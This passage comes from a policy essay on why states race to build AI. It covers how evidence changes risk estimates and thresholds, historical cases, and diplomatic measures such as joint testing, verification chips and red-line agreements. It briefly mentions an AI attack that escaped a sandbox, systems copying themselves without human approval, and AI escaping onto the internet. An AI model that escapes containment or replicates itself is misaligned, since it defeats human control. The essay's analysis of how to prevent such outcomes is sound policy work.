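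These governments disagree sharply about the tests from the start, but much smaller doubts can also cause lasting disagreement. Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz, in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016), studied people who are almost certain how evidence relates to the truth. They proved that even a vanishingly small uncertainty about this can leave substantial disagreement after infinitely many shared observations. Whether the disagreement lasts depends on how much probability people give to interpretations far from the one they expect.

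AI researchers already disagree in this way about real events. Yann LeCun attributed the attack on Hugging Face to badly designed sandboxes. If he is right, such an attack was about equally likely whether or not advanced AI can be controlled, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Someone who thinks a controllable agent would have stayed inside even a leaky sandbox should give the attack a higher ratio.

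No accepted method can settle which ratio is correct. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of extinction risk, unlike nearly all other quantitative forecasts that policymakers see, "are not the result of a validated model or method". The essay concludes that governments shouldn't base policy on these estimates. That may go too far, because a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to race. But the criticism explains why a state could accept every fact its rival showed it and still reject the rival's estimate.

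All these disputes are about facts. *Why They Disagree* sorts the arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises, and notes that the two sides remain divided even though both want to avoid a catastrophe. A disagreement about what will happen can therefore look like a clash of values when it persists despite years of evidence.

### Facts that feed into the threshold

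The second premise is only that basic preferences aren't true or false. A state's tolerance threshold isn't a basic preference, because how much a state values winning, restraint and catastrophe depends partly on its beliefs.

A state's threshold can change when it learns how severe a catastrophe would be, even if it cares about human lives exactly as much as before. For example, a state might value a safe win at 100, restraint at 90 and catastrophe at 0. If it learns that the disaster it fears would leave most people alive, and raises the value of catastrophe to 50, its threshold doubles from 10 to 20 percent.

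Beliefs about the rival matter just as much. State B values restraint at only 0.40 because it expects a hostile rival to dominate it. B might learn from good intelligence that the rival would use a lead in AI mainly to get richer. If that raised the value of restraint to 0.85, B's threshold would fall from 60 to 15 percent, and B would stop racing even though its estimate of the danger, *p*, was still 20 percent and its basic attitude to risk had not changed.

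A single discovery can also raise both the estimated risk of catastrophe and the threshold at which a state stops racing. Suppose a state with A's preferences adopts the median expert's estimates of 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Learning that progress is rapid ought to stop the state from racing, since its threshold is 5 percent. But faster progress would also make a rival's lead more dangerous. If restraint fell from 0.95 to 0.85 as a result, the threshold would rise to 15 percent and the state would keep racing.

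Some people's thresholds are so low that the size of the risk hardly matters. One sceptic in the 2023 collaboration wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought the same policy was right whether the chance of losing most of humanity was 1 percent or 25 percent. Such people could support the concerned group's policies without accepting its estimate of the risk.

### Risk-taking after crises and violence

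Events may also change people's attitude to risk itself. People who grew up in the Great Depression have a reputation for avoiding risk, and Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel tested this idea in *Depression Babies* (2011), using American household surveys from 1960 to 2007. People who had lived through poor stock market returns said they were less willing to take financial risks. They were also less likely to own shares, and those who did put less of their money into them. Recent returns had more influence than earlier ones, especially on the young.

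The same people were more pessimistic about future returns. Someone who expects shares to do badly has a good reason to avoid them, whatever their attitude to risk. Even the answers about willingness to take risks are ambiguous, because the survey asked about taking them in the expectation of higher returns, and a pessimist may doubt that returns will be higher.

Callen, Isaqzadeh, Long and Sprenger removed much of this ambiguity in *Violence and Risk Preference* (2014) by offering people in Afghanistan gambles with stated odds. They randomly chose some participants to recall a frightening experience, and used military records to identify who had lived near attacks. People who had lived near attacks and were asked to recall a frightening experience showed an especially strong preference for certain outcomes over risky ones. Since everyone knew the odds, pessimism about the gamble can't easily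 explain the result.

The study comes close to showing that fear changes attitudes to risk, not just beliefs. But the researchers couldn't assign violence at random, so people in violent districts may have differed in other ways, and some may have distrusted a promise to pay out on a gamble. The effect also concerned certainty, which an AI race doesn't offer, because a state that holds back is still exposed to what its rival does.

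Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch's review *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* (2018) finds that attitudes to risk are moderately stable. People who are more cautious than others tend to remain so, but everyone's level of caution can drift with age, shift after a crisis or disaster, and vary temporarily with stress and emotion. Survivors of natural disasters became more cautious in some studies and bolder in others. If this carries over to governments, a frightening AI accident may not make leaders less willing to take risks.

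A government's beliefs and preferences can change faster than those of any individual in these studies, because its leaders can be replaced. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government, although no new evidence about AI had appeared that day. Trump may have judged the danger differently, been more willing to accept it, or objected to regulation for reasons that had little to do with either.

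### Japan in 1941

Japan's attack on the United States is a famous case of leaders ignoring bad odds. In the summer of 1941, young officials and officers at the government's Total War Research Institute formed a mock cabinet and simulated a war with America. In August, they told members of the real cabinet that they had concluded Japan would lose. In Naoki Inose's reconstruction, the army minister, Hideki Tōjō, replied that real wars don't follow such plans, and that Japan hadn't expected to beat Russia in 1904 either.

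The alternative to war looked terrible too. The United States had frozen Japan's assets in July, which cut off most of its oil, and its terms for a settlement included Japan's withdrawal from China. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, compared the country to a patient who would decline steadily without a dangerous operation. Tōjō, prime minister by then, told a conference in November that Japan might sink to a third-class power within two or three years if it did nothing. On a scale where defeat is 0 and victory is 1, leaders who valued that decline at 0.1 would have gone to war at up to a 90 percent chance of defeat, even if they did not enjoy gambling.

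Historians disagree about how much of the decision this explains. *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, treats the decision as a rational choice between two repugnant options. Kuniaki Makino, an economic historian who studied the army's wartime economists, draws on prospect theory, in which people accept long odds to avoid a certain loss. That would make the attitude to risk part of the cause. Eri Hotta's *Japan 1941* (2013) puts more weight on leaders who privately doubted the war but each waited for someone else to stop it. If she is right, the government resembles the three factions more than State B.

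The leaders expected to lose a long war of production, but a plan they adopted in November relied on Germany defeating Britain and the Americans losing the will to fight. They also badly underestimated how much merchant shipping Japan would lose. Better evidence on these points might have mattered. The Soviet counter-offensive outside Moscow, which cast doubt on a German victory, began only two days before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

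The accurate part of the assessment may even have encouraged war. American shipyards were outbuilding Japan's, so Japan's chances would get worse the longer it waited. The same figures made both war and delay look dangerous, raising the equivalents of both *p* and *p*\*. Japan's decision is therefore poor evidence that facts can't change a determined government's mind. The facts its leaders knew gave them reasons for haste as well as caution, and they were wrong about other facts.

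### Nuclear winter

Research on nuclear winter put the opposite kind of pressure on governments, because it suggested that even a successful attack would be disastrous for the attacker. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published calculations in *Science* suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to freeze the interiors of continents for months. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov reached similar conclusions in Moscow. Their work relied partly on an American climate model, so the agreement was weaker confirmation than it seemed, but it let scientists on both sides describe the same danger.

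The research concerned the outcomes in the basic decision. A government that had hoped to win a nuclear war now had reason to think victory would resemble catastrophe, so it would be willing to run less risk. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the models had been "a great stimulus" to act. The climate scientist Alan Robock, who has worked on the subject since the 1980s, cites that remark as evidence that the research helped end the arms race.

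Lawrence Badash's history, *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), gives reasons for doubt on the American side. The Defense Department argued that its arms build-up would prevent nuclear war and therefore nuclear winter, so officials could accept that the catastrophe would be worse than they had thought and still keep the same policy. Ronald Reagan had also said in 1982, before the research appeared, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Anyone who already believed this would have learned little from the research about how bad a nuclear war would be.

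In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more detailed model and found much milder cooling than earlier studies had. If policy had followed the latest estimate, this should have eased some of the pressure to disarm, but Gorbachev and Reagan signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles the next year. Gorbachev had other reasons to sign, including the cost of the arms race and the Chernobyl disaster. He had also come to power only in 1985, so the change of leader may explain what looks like a government responding to evidence. His testimony is the best evidence that the research mattered, but he gave it years later and had reason to present his decisions as a response to science.

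### The claim that survives

Much of what people call a state's attitude to risk consists of beliefs about its rival, the effects of a lead and how a catastrophe would unfold. Evidence can change all of these beliefs, and so change the threshold. Fear, age and elections can change the rest of the attitude, but they don't give anyone a reason to think the old attitude was mistaken.

The claim holds in one situation, where two states agree on every relevant fact, including the chance of losing control, the consequences of losing it, and what each would do with a lead, but one state still wants to race. Further evidence could not show that this state is wrong, because it would have no false belief left to correct. No two governments are close to such agreement about AI. State B's 60 percent threshold may rest on a misjudgement of its rival, so its willingness to gamble can't be attributed to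 preference alone until someone has checked.

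## Which diplomatic measures suit which difference

A negotiator who wants States A and B to stop racing can try to change how likely they think catastrophe is, what they would get by racing or holding back, or what they expect their rival to do. A measure that would stop one state may have no effect on the other.

### What each measure changes

The table sorts the main measures by their direct effect. Two of the examples rely on a chip design that Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. In this design, a processor attached to each AI chip would let a country prove to others what the chip had computed, and could block uses that a treaty forbade.

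| Measure | Current proposal or practice | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Joint testing | A network of government AI institutes, without China, has tested models together since 2024 | Changes *p* |
| Incident reports | The channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 | Changes *p* |
| Shared research | The International AI Safety Report, with advisers from about 30 countries, including China | Changes *p* |
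| Sharing benefits | Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), under which the United States and its allies would share the benefits of safe AI | Makes restraint more attractive |
| Security guarantees | Chips that protect each country's sovereignty | Makes restraint more attractive |
| Smaller winner's advantage | A 2023 proposal to leave the most advanced AI to a single multinational consortium | Makes winning less attractive |
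| Credible penalties | Threats to sabotage a rival's data centres | Makes racing less attractive |
| Verification | Chips that prove what they have computed | Changes what a state expects its rival to do |

Benefits, guarantees and penalties change a state's tolerance threshold without changing its attitude to risk. A security guarantee makes State B safer if B holds back, but if the guarantee lapsed, B would be as willing to gamble as before.

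The model by Abraham and colleagues at RAND shows how sharing the prize could work. In the earlier example, the winner gets 100 and the loser 20, and racing gains a state 20 on average. A state that counts the catastrophic risk as a loss of 15 therefore races whatever its rival does. If a treaty required the winner to give the loser 20, they would end up with 80 and 40, and racing would gain only 10. The danger and the total prize would not change, but each state would now hold back if it expected the other to.

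Many measures also have side effects. Joint testing may show a state that its rival is ahead, and so give it a reason to race harder. A threat to sabotage data centres may deter racing, but it confirms the threatened state's fear that its rival is hostile.

### Where effort is likely to be wasted

State A values racing at 0.98 and restraint at 0.95, while State B values them at 0.80 and 0.40. A diplomatic measure could make either state hold back by raising the value of restraint above that of racing, or by providing evidence that raises the state's estimate of the risk above its threshold.

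A needs a rise of 0.03 and B needs 0.40, but A isn't necessarily easier to satisfy, because the two scales can't be compared. One unit on each scale is the distance from catastrophe to a safe win as that state sees it, and the two distances need not be equal. If A valued that distance at $1,000 trillion and B at $20 trillion, A's rise would be worth $30 trillion and B's $8 trillion.

It is safer to make the comparison within each state. For A, the value of restraint has to rise by 60 percent of the gap between its present value and the value of a safe win. For B, it has to rise by 67 percent of the gap. The fraction is 1 − *p*/*p*\*, which doesn't change if a state's utilities are rescaled. It doesn't measure how hard it would be to raise the value of restraint by that much, which may be far harder for one state than for the other.

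Neither state can predict that evidence will lead it to stop. A state that expects a study to raise its estimate on average should already have raised the estimate. A should therefore put the chance that a study will raise its estimate from 2 percent to 5 percent or more at no more than two in five, and B should put the chance of a rise from 20 percent to 60 percent or more at no more than one in three.

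The difference between the states appears once the negotiator has a view of what the evidence will show. If the risk is really about 25 percent, good research should move both states' estimates towards that figure, which would stop A but not B. The same is true for any figure between the two thresholds.

Suppose also that B objects to restraint mainly because a rival might dominate it, while A objects mainly because it would lose some commercial gains. A security guarantee might then raise the value of restraint to 0.85 for B, but only to 0.96 for A.

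| State | Diagnosis | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right: it underestimates the danger | Research raises its estimate to 25% | Holds back, because its threshold is 5% |
| A | Wrong: it accepts a high risk | A guarantee lowers its threshold to 4% | Races, because its estimate is still 2% |
| B | Right: it accepts a high risk | A guarantee lowers its threshold to 15% | Holds back, because its estimate is 20% |
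| B | Wrong: it underestimates the danger | Research raises its estimate to 25% | Races, because its threshold is 60% |

A wrong diagnosis can also make the right measure harder to use later. If the research put the risk at 10 percent instead of 25, A would still stop, but B's estimate would fall from 20 percent to 10. The guarantee would then no longer stop B, because even with it B would accept a risk of up to 15 percent. Hiding the research would be a poor solution, because A has little reason to believe a negotiator who publishes only alarming findings.

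Penalties raise the same problem of diagnosis. Fudenberg and Koh point to work by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) and the AI Futures Project (2026) on how threats to sabotage or destroy data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. Suppose sabotage would leave either state with an outcome worth 0.20 on its own scale. A would stop racing if it put the chance of sabotage above about 4 percent, but B would stop only if it put the chance above 67 percent. A threat that easily deters A could therefore fail to stop B and also provoke it.

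### What verification can do

B may place a low value on restraint mostly because it expects its rival to race. Suppose restraint is worth 0.90 to B if the rival also holds back, but 0.30 if the rival races. An average value of 0.40 means that B thinks the rival has a five in six chance of racing. If inspections brought that chance below one in six, restraint would be worth more than 0.80. B would then hold back, provided that racing was still worth 0.80, even without payment or new evidence about the danger of AI.

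Verification also makes cheating less profitable. Abraham and colleagues consider states that choose their pace in every round until AGI arrives. Each holds back as long as the other does, but after any breach both race until the end. A state that cheats therefore has a head start only until its rival responds.

Take the earlier figures, with a cost of 15 for catastrophic risk, a gain of 20 from racing alone, and a 10 percent chance that AGI arrives in any round. Assume that ordinary AI earns the same returns at either pace. A state that cheats for one round before its rival reacts gains 2 on average, because AGI probably won't arrive in that round, and it loses 15 by setting off a permanent race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay, although racing would be the better choice if the states chose only once. If detection took longer, the expected gain would be larger:

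| Rounds before the rival responds | Expected gain from the head start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 8.2 |
| 13 | 14.9 |
| 14 | 15.4 |

Inspectors would have to expose a breach within 13 rounds. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar effect when firms can hide their most advanced systems for a fixed time before deploying them. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.

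A state must also trust the inspection equipment. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and a suspicious government could fear a similar weakness in a chip. They suggest passing everything through two security processors, one from each bloc, and shutting the device down if the outputs differ. Alternatively, each bloc could design the tamper-proof casing for the other bloc's chips, which would give it a reason to make the casing strong.

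Aarne and Petrie calculate that thoroughly testing one chip in every thousand at the factory would have a 63 percent chance of exposing a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. By the same formula, the chance falls to about 10 percent for a batch of 100. Random checks would therefore protect better against a secret race than against theft, because training a powerful model in secret would take many chips, while stealing an existing model might take only one compromised device. The system is still a proposal and would need an international body to run it.

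### Agreements that start with an alarm

Differences between two parties often make a deal possible. Lax and Sebenius (1986), in *Manager as Negotiator*, recommend different deals for different kinds of disagreement. Parties with different forecasts can make a contingent agreement, whose obligations begin only if a specified event occurs. Parties with different attitudes to risk can gain by shifting risk to the party that minds it less.

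The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen* gives the example of a teenager who promises to pay her monthly phone bill by babysitting. Her parents can agree on the condition that she work in the family business to make up any shortfall. If she means what she says, she should lose nothing by accepting the condition. Her parents, who expect a shortfall, are protected if one occurs.

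The equivalent for AI is a red-line agreement, under which states keep developing AI but must stop if a specified warning appears. Western and Chinese scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed several red lines, including one against systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. A government that thinks its systems will never do this could promise to stop if they did, and expect to give up little by promising.

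Suppose a warning appears in 80 percent of cases where control is about to fail and in 10 percent of cases where it would have held. Both states stop when they see the warning, and each then receives its usual value for restraint. If control is about to fail and no warning appears, catastrophe follows. The table compares this warning with one that appears in only 20 percent of the cases where control is about to fail.

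| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Racing without an agreement | 0.980 | 0.800 |
| Racing with the 80% warning | 0.990 | 0.816 |
| Racing with the 20% warning | 0.979 | 0.768 |

Both states gain from the better warning and lose from the worse one. A expects a false alarm about one time in ten, but each would lower its payoff by only 0.05, the difference between a safe win and restraint. On average, false alarms would lower A's payoff by less than 0.005, while holding back from the start would lower it by 0.03.

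The poor warning fails because it usually comes too late or not at all. The agreement is worthwhile for A only if the warning is more than 2.6 times as likely in dangerous cases as in safe ones, and for B only if it is more than 6 times as likely. Each state would stop on its own at these same ratios, so any warning good enough to justify signing would also give the state a reason to keep its promise. The agreement would mainly assure each state that the other would stop too.

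That assurance depends on both sides being able to see the warning. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2020) assumes that the parties' private information becomes public, or at least verifiable, by the time they must carry out the contract. If an AI model copied itself inside a secret laboratory, a foreign government would have no proof of it. The developers could also rename the incident or argue that a human had approved the copying. A usable red line needs a precise test and inspectors with access to the results.

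Discussing such an agreement can change what the parties believe. *Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) studies two people who start with the same beliefs, have different private information, and know what kinds of information the other might have. It shows that discussing whether a bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable. If A signed quickly, B might suspect that A had secret tests showing that only B's models would cross the red line.

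This problem is less severe for rival governments, because they don't begin with the same beliefs. Private information can still hinder agreement. *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* shows that even people with different starting beliefs may refuse to take either side of a bet over a range of odds. But a red line is only partly a bet, because stopping before a shared catastrophe helps both states. They could want the agreement even if their beliefs were identical.

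A contingent agreement may also replace a better one. *Contracting on Litigation* (Spier and Prescott 2018) models opponents in a lawsuit who disagree about the likely verdict. Contracts that depend on the verdict let them limit their risk or bet on the result, so more of them go to trial instead of settling. A red line could likewise encourage racing. State D puts the risk at 20 percent and holds back. With a warning that appears in 80 percent of dangerous cases, it values racing at 0.948, just below the 0.95 it assigns to restraint. If the warning appeared in 90 percent of dangerous cases, racing would be worth 0.967 and D would join the race. That would be reasonable if the warning were that reliable, but dangerous if D overestimated its reliability.

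Negotiators may miss these agreements. Kray, Lind and Thompson argue that people are more likely to create them when they treat their differences as a problem to solve together. They expect this to happen less often when negotiators' concern for the relationship is out of balance with their accountability. An envoy who answers to a suspicious government at home and has no working relationship with the other side fits that description.

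### Risks that cannot change hands

Shifting risk is simple when the risk is financial. Suppose a joint research centre has an even chance of earning each of two partners $100 billion or nothing. A cautious partner might value its share at $40 billion, while a risk-neutral one would value it at $50 billion. If the cautious partner sells its share to the other for $45 billion, each gains $5 billion by its own valuation.

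Deals that shift financial risk to the other party can weaken incentives. *Financial Risk and the Burdens of Contracts* describes an artist who sold designs under a contract without royalties. The buyer bore the uncertainty, which it was better able to absorb, but the artist lost any direct incentive to spend extra time making the designs excellent. To get this protection, she also had to signal a lack of confidence in her work. A government that asked its rival to bear the financial risk of a joint AI project might also seem to lack confidence in its work, and might then take less care with the project.

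The method fails for a shared catastrophe. B may be far more willing than A to risk extinction, but it can't take over A's share of the risk, because A's people would die too. Even if B paid A in advance, as Caplan paid Yudkowsky, A would still be in danger. Letting B do all the dangerous work would increase the risk to both if B took fewer precautions than A.

States could still share the costs of avoiding catastrophe. The state less averse to financial risk could insure the other against losses from a pause, or guarantee it a minimum return on a joint safety project. It could also host riskier experiments if a failure would stay within its borders, but few governments would believe that of an AI system that might escape onto the internet.

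### How caution affects the terms

Even when two states want an agreement, their attitudes to risk may affect who gets the better deal. In 1981 Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved that a more risk-averse bargainer gets worse terms under two standard theories of bargaining. One of them, John Nash's bargaining solution, predicts the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains in utility compared with having no deal.

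Suppose two states are dividing 100 units of computing power, and get nothing if they fail to agree. One is risk-neutral, and the other's utility is the square root of the units it receives. Nash's solution maximises

$$x\sqrt{100-x},$$

where *x* is the risk-neutral state's share. The maximum is at *x* = 66.7, so the cautious state gets only 33.3. The other theory, by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, gives each side the same fraction of the most utility it could hope for. The cautious state then gets 38.2, which is still less than half.

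The cautious state is easier to pressure because it is more afraid that talks will fail. If the states began with an even split, the risk-neutral one would accept almost a 2 percent chance that talks would collapse in order to gain one more unit, while the cautious one would accept only about 1 percent.

Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, find that a more risk-averse bargainer is sure to get worse terms only if they are more averse to every possible gamble. For any bargainer, they show, there is another who is more averse to all gambles except those that could end in a breakdown or a comparably bad deal, yet who gets better terms from every opponent. Aversion to risking a breakdown, or a deal almost as bad, is what weakens a bargainer in Nash's theory. A government that is cautious in trade or finance may therefore still be a tough negotiator over AI if it doesn't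 much fear a race.

The effect of risk aversion can also reverse when the agreement is risky. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, consider deals that might leave one side worse off than no deal. The more risk-averse that side is, the better the terms it will demand. Suppose a state has 100 units without an agreement, and signing one carries a 20 percent chance that its rival cheats and leaves it with 25. To accept, a risk-neutral state would need to end up with about 119 units if the rival complied. The state with square-root utility would need about 127.

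An AI agreement involves both kinds of risk, because a rival may cheat on a pause and a breakdown may lead to a dangerous race. Caution weakens a state's bargaining position to the extent that the state fears the race, but strengthens it to the extent that the state fears the agreement. Neither theorem shows which effect is larger, because the classical result assumes agreements without risk, and Roth and Rothblum work out exactly when caution helps, but only for cases where the outcome of disagreement is certain.

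Either pessimism or risk aversion can lead a bargainer to settle for less, so the two can be mistaken for each other. Dickinson measured both beliefs and risk preferences in a bargaining experiment to separate them. The average participant was risk-averse but optimistic, and optimism had the larger effect on bargaining. If governments resemble these participants, a state's stubbornness may reflect its expectations more than its attitude to risk, though laboratory subjects are weak evidence about governments.

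These effects give states reasons to misrepresent what they think. A government that fears a race may play down the danger so that its rival can't exploit the fear. The same government may exaggerate its fear of being cheated to win more inspections or compensation. Martin Osborne finds in a simple bargaining model that a person may want to appear more risk-averse than they are. But two alarmed states that hide their alarm are more likely to mistake each other for optimists and race.

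### When the diagnosis is uncertain

A negotiator who can't tell whether a state resembles A or B could offer it a choice between two agreements, designed so that the two kinds of state prefer different ones. The first could be the red line with the 80 percent warning, and the second an immediate pause with the security guarantee.

| | No agreement | Red line | Pause with guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
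| State A | 0.98 | 0.990 | 0.96 |
| State B | 0.80 | 0.816 | 0.85 |

A would choose the red line, because it thinks the warning will probably never appear. B would choose the pause, because the guarantee removes most of what it fears about restraint. Each state would judge its choice better than an unrestricted race, and the choice would give the negotiator evidence about why that state had been racing. A would lose 0.03 by choosing the pause instead, and B would lose 0.034 by choosing the red line. A state might still choose the other's agreement to mislead the negotiator if it expected to gain more than that in later talks.

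The negotiator should have verification ready before making the offer, because neither agreement is worth much without it. Joint research should continue whichever agreement the state chooses. The terms should allow for revision, because the research may persuade A to accept a full pause or lower B's estimate enough that B needs a stronger guarantee. A state that rejects both agreements may doubt that its rival would comply with either, so the negotiator should offer stronger inspections before larger benefits or more evidence of danger.
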